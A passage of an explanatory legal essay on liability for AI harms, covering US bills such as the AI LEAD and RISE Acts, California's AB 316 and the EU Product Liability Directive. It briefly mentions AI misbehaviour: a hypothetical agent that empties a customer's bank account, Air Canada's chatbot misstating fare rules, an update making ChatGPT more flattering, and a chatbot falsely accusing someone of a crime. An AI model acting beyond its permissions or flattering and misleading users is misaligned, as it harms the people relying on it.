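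Several smaller provisions would strengthen claims that comment k has never blocked. Terms of use could not waive a user's rights. A court would presume that a danger is not obvious to anyone under 18, so a company could not easily argue that a teenager needed no warning. Compliance with safety regulations would count in the developer's favour but would not decide the case. The act would cover any suit filed after it passed, including one over an earlier death.

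The AI LEAD Act has support from some lawyers who represent injured people. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* quotes praise from the American Association for Justice, the trial lawyers' organisation, and from the Social Media Victims Law Center. In late August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* page still listed the bill as introduced.

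### Immunity in return for documentation

Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed nearly the opposite three months before Durbin and Hawley. Under the *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), a developer would be immune from suits over its product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used the product to serve a client. In exchange, the developer would have to publish three kinds of information and keep it current:

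- a model card, which describes the training data, the tests, the intended uses and the known limitations;
- the model specification, meaning the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, including hidden prompts and the guidance given to the people who rate its replies;
- clear documentation for professionals of the ways in which the product is known to fail.

The developer could black out trade secrets in the specification only if they were unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each deletion in writing. It would have 30 days to update everything after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new kind of failure. If it missed that deadline, it would lose its immunity for later harm that the delay caused.

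The doctor's role here resembles the one that lets a drug company warn doctors instead of patients, but the RISE Act's immunity is much broader than comment k. Suppose a hospital tool confuses two drug names in one of every 10,000 summaries, and the developer knows that a $1 million check would catch nine in ten of these mistakes. A comment k defence would fail, since the developer could have avoided most of the danger. Under the RISE Act, a developer that had documented the fault and skipped the check would be immune unless a court considered its decision reckless rather than merely careless. The patient could still sue the doctor, but a careful doctor might well miss such a rare error, and then nobody would compensate the patient.

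The definition of an error covers false or misleading output "that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm", along with failures to do what the product represents itself as able to do. A developer could therefore have immunity for a harmful answer it should have foreseen but not for one that nobody could have foreseen, unless that answer fell under the second part of the definition. This is hard to justify, and a later draft would probably correct it.

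The RISE Act of 2025 would change little for families suing over chatbots, because Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer were not clients of a professional using the product. It would also preserve existing immunities under state law or at common law, so a developer could still try comment k in cases the act did not reach. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, from the senator's office, argues that a patchwork of state liability rules discourages investment in professional tools. The bill was meant to take effect on 1 December 2025, but PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* page shows that it has not moved past the Senate Commerce Committee.

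### Bills that would override state law

Congress could also take the question away from the states. In 2026, members of both chambers drafted bills that would override some state law on AI, but none appears to have become law.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

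Those words probably would not reach ordinary product liability. Section 402A covers ladders and drain cleaners as well as software, so it is hard to say that it targets AI. Developers would presumably argue that a verdict against a company for how it trained its model has the same effect as a statute about training. If a court agreed, families would have no design claim for three years, and developers would not need the comment k defence against such claims.

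Senate negotiators had a draft of their own by September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, allow the government to block unsafe models and override state AI laws. This comes closer to Sharkey's scheme, since an official could stop a release. Its effect on lawsuits would depend on whether injured people could sue for a breach of the duty and whether "state AI laws" included court decisions. If people could not sue under the bill and it also overrode court decisions, developers would get more protection than comment k has given to anyone except drug makers.

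In October a House Democrat proposed draft legislation that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### Blaming the machine in California

Under California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a company sued over harm from AI that it developed, modified or used may not argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

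The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no case in which that argument had succeeded. It cites a failed attempt in Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket for his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and described the chatbot as a "separate legal entity". A tribunal ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

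Blaming the machine and relying on comment k can sound alike in court, but they are different arguments. A company that blames the machine denies responsibility for what the machine did, whereas a company that relies on comment k accepts that its own product caused the injury and claims that nobody could have made it safer. In the earlier example of the agent that empties a customer's bank account, AB 316 prevents the developer from defending itself by arguing that the agent decided to do so on its own. The developer can still try to prove that no known training method, spending limit or monitor would have prevented the loss.

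The text supports this reading. TechNet, a trade association, and the California Chamber of Commerce had objected that the bill might keep out evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The enacted law, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, explicitly preserves all three, along with "any other affirmative defense". That phrase would include comment k if a California court extended the rule to AI. Plaintiffs will probably object when a developer's evidence of unavoidable danger is little more than testimony that the model is unpredictable. Their objection would be reasonable if the developer had set no limits on what the agent could do.

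The committee's analysis also mentions SB 813, a bill of the same year under which private organisations chosen by the state's attorney general would certify AI models. Courts would presume that the developer of a certified model was not liable unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. The bill was still in committee when AB 316 was under debate, and does not appear to have passed.

### The European defence for undiscoverable risks

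*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) defines software as a product, and one of its introductory paragraphs treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, as DataGuidance's *EU* summary notes. EU member states must bring their own laws into line with the directive, which covers products first put on the market after 8 December 2026. A chatbot released in November 2026 therefore falls under the 1985 rules, unless a court decides that a later update turned it into a new product.

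A product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect". The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. It can also presume a defect, causation or both if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. The company may rebut each presumption. These rules would spare European families much of the trouble with expert witnesses that Ramakrishnan describes in America.

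In Europe, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This development-risk defence is narrower than comment k, which also covers known dangers such as those of the rabies vaccine. European law has no special defence for a known danger that nobody can remove. The developer would have to argue earlier in the case that its model was not defective, because people who had read its warnings were not entitled to expect perfect safety.

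In 2001 an English judge, applying the 1985 directive, held suppliers liable for blood infected with hepatitis C, although for part of the period in question no test could detect the virus in a particular bag. The defence failed because everyone in the field knew that some bags were infected. The Supreme Court of Colorado had counted the same kind of knowledge in the blood bank's favour. A chatbot developer that compared its product with blood would therefore probably lose the defence in Europe.

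The date at which a court assesses knowledge also differs for software. For an ordinary product, it is the day the product went on sale. The new text adds the period in which the product was "within the manufacturer's control", and a manufacturer that can still supply updates has control. Suppose a developer releases a chatbot in January 2027, psychiatrists identify a new danger in June, and the chatbot injures someone in September. On the most natural reading, the developer can no longer use the defence, even though it could not have discovered the danger in January, because it still controlled the product in June. A rival that published a downloadable model in January and could not change the copies would have a better argument that its control ended then.

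Makers of ordinary goods can also avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. Software makers cannot make this argument while the product is under their control, if the defect came from the software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update. The rule is meant to cover changes like OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made ChatGPT more flattering.

This table compares the two defences for a model that the developer runs itself.

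| The danger | Comment k, if a court extended it to AI | The European development-risk defence |
|---|---|---|
| Experts know about it at release, and no feasible design removes it | Protects the developer if the benefits justify the risk and it warned users | Gives no protection |
| Nobody could have discovered it before the injury | Protects the developer if the evidence at the time justified the release | Protects the developer, except where a state has dropped the defence |
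| Experts discover it after release but before the injury | Protects the developer only if it warned users and no fix was feasible | Probably gives no protection |
| Experts could have discovered it, but the developer never looked | Gives no protection | Gives no protection |

EU member states can drop the development-risk defence. A state whose law already makes companies pay for undiscoverable defects may keep that rule if it notifies the European Commission by 9 December 2026. A state that wants to introduce such a rule may do so only for specific categories of product. The rule must serve a public interest and go no further than necessary, and the state must wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. A government could therefore drop the defence for AI companions, for example, but probably not for all software.

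Nine countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, keep the defence in their laws or drafts, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026). Finland's draft leaves it out, as Finnish law always has. Hungary restricts the defence for medicines that patients used as instructed, so medicines are among the products it treats most strictly, whereas American law treats them most leniently.

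### Late laws and a missing companion

Many states will miss the deadline. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in the summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had transposed the directive. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Austria had no government bill in parliament on 4 December, five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

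The delays matter because, as Freeman and colleagues point out, the directive does not apply directly in the member states. Until a state passes its law, someone injured by a chatbot there will have to rely mainly on the old rules, which judges will interpret to fit the new ones where the wording allows.

The European Commission also proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make it easier to sue over careless uses of AI, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 socialist and green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right thought the EU's AI Act was enough. The gap in EU law is widest for people with no physical or psychological injury. The product directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so if a chatbot ruined a man's reputation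 by falsely saying he had committed a crime, he would have to sue under ordinary national law.
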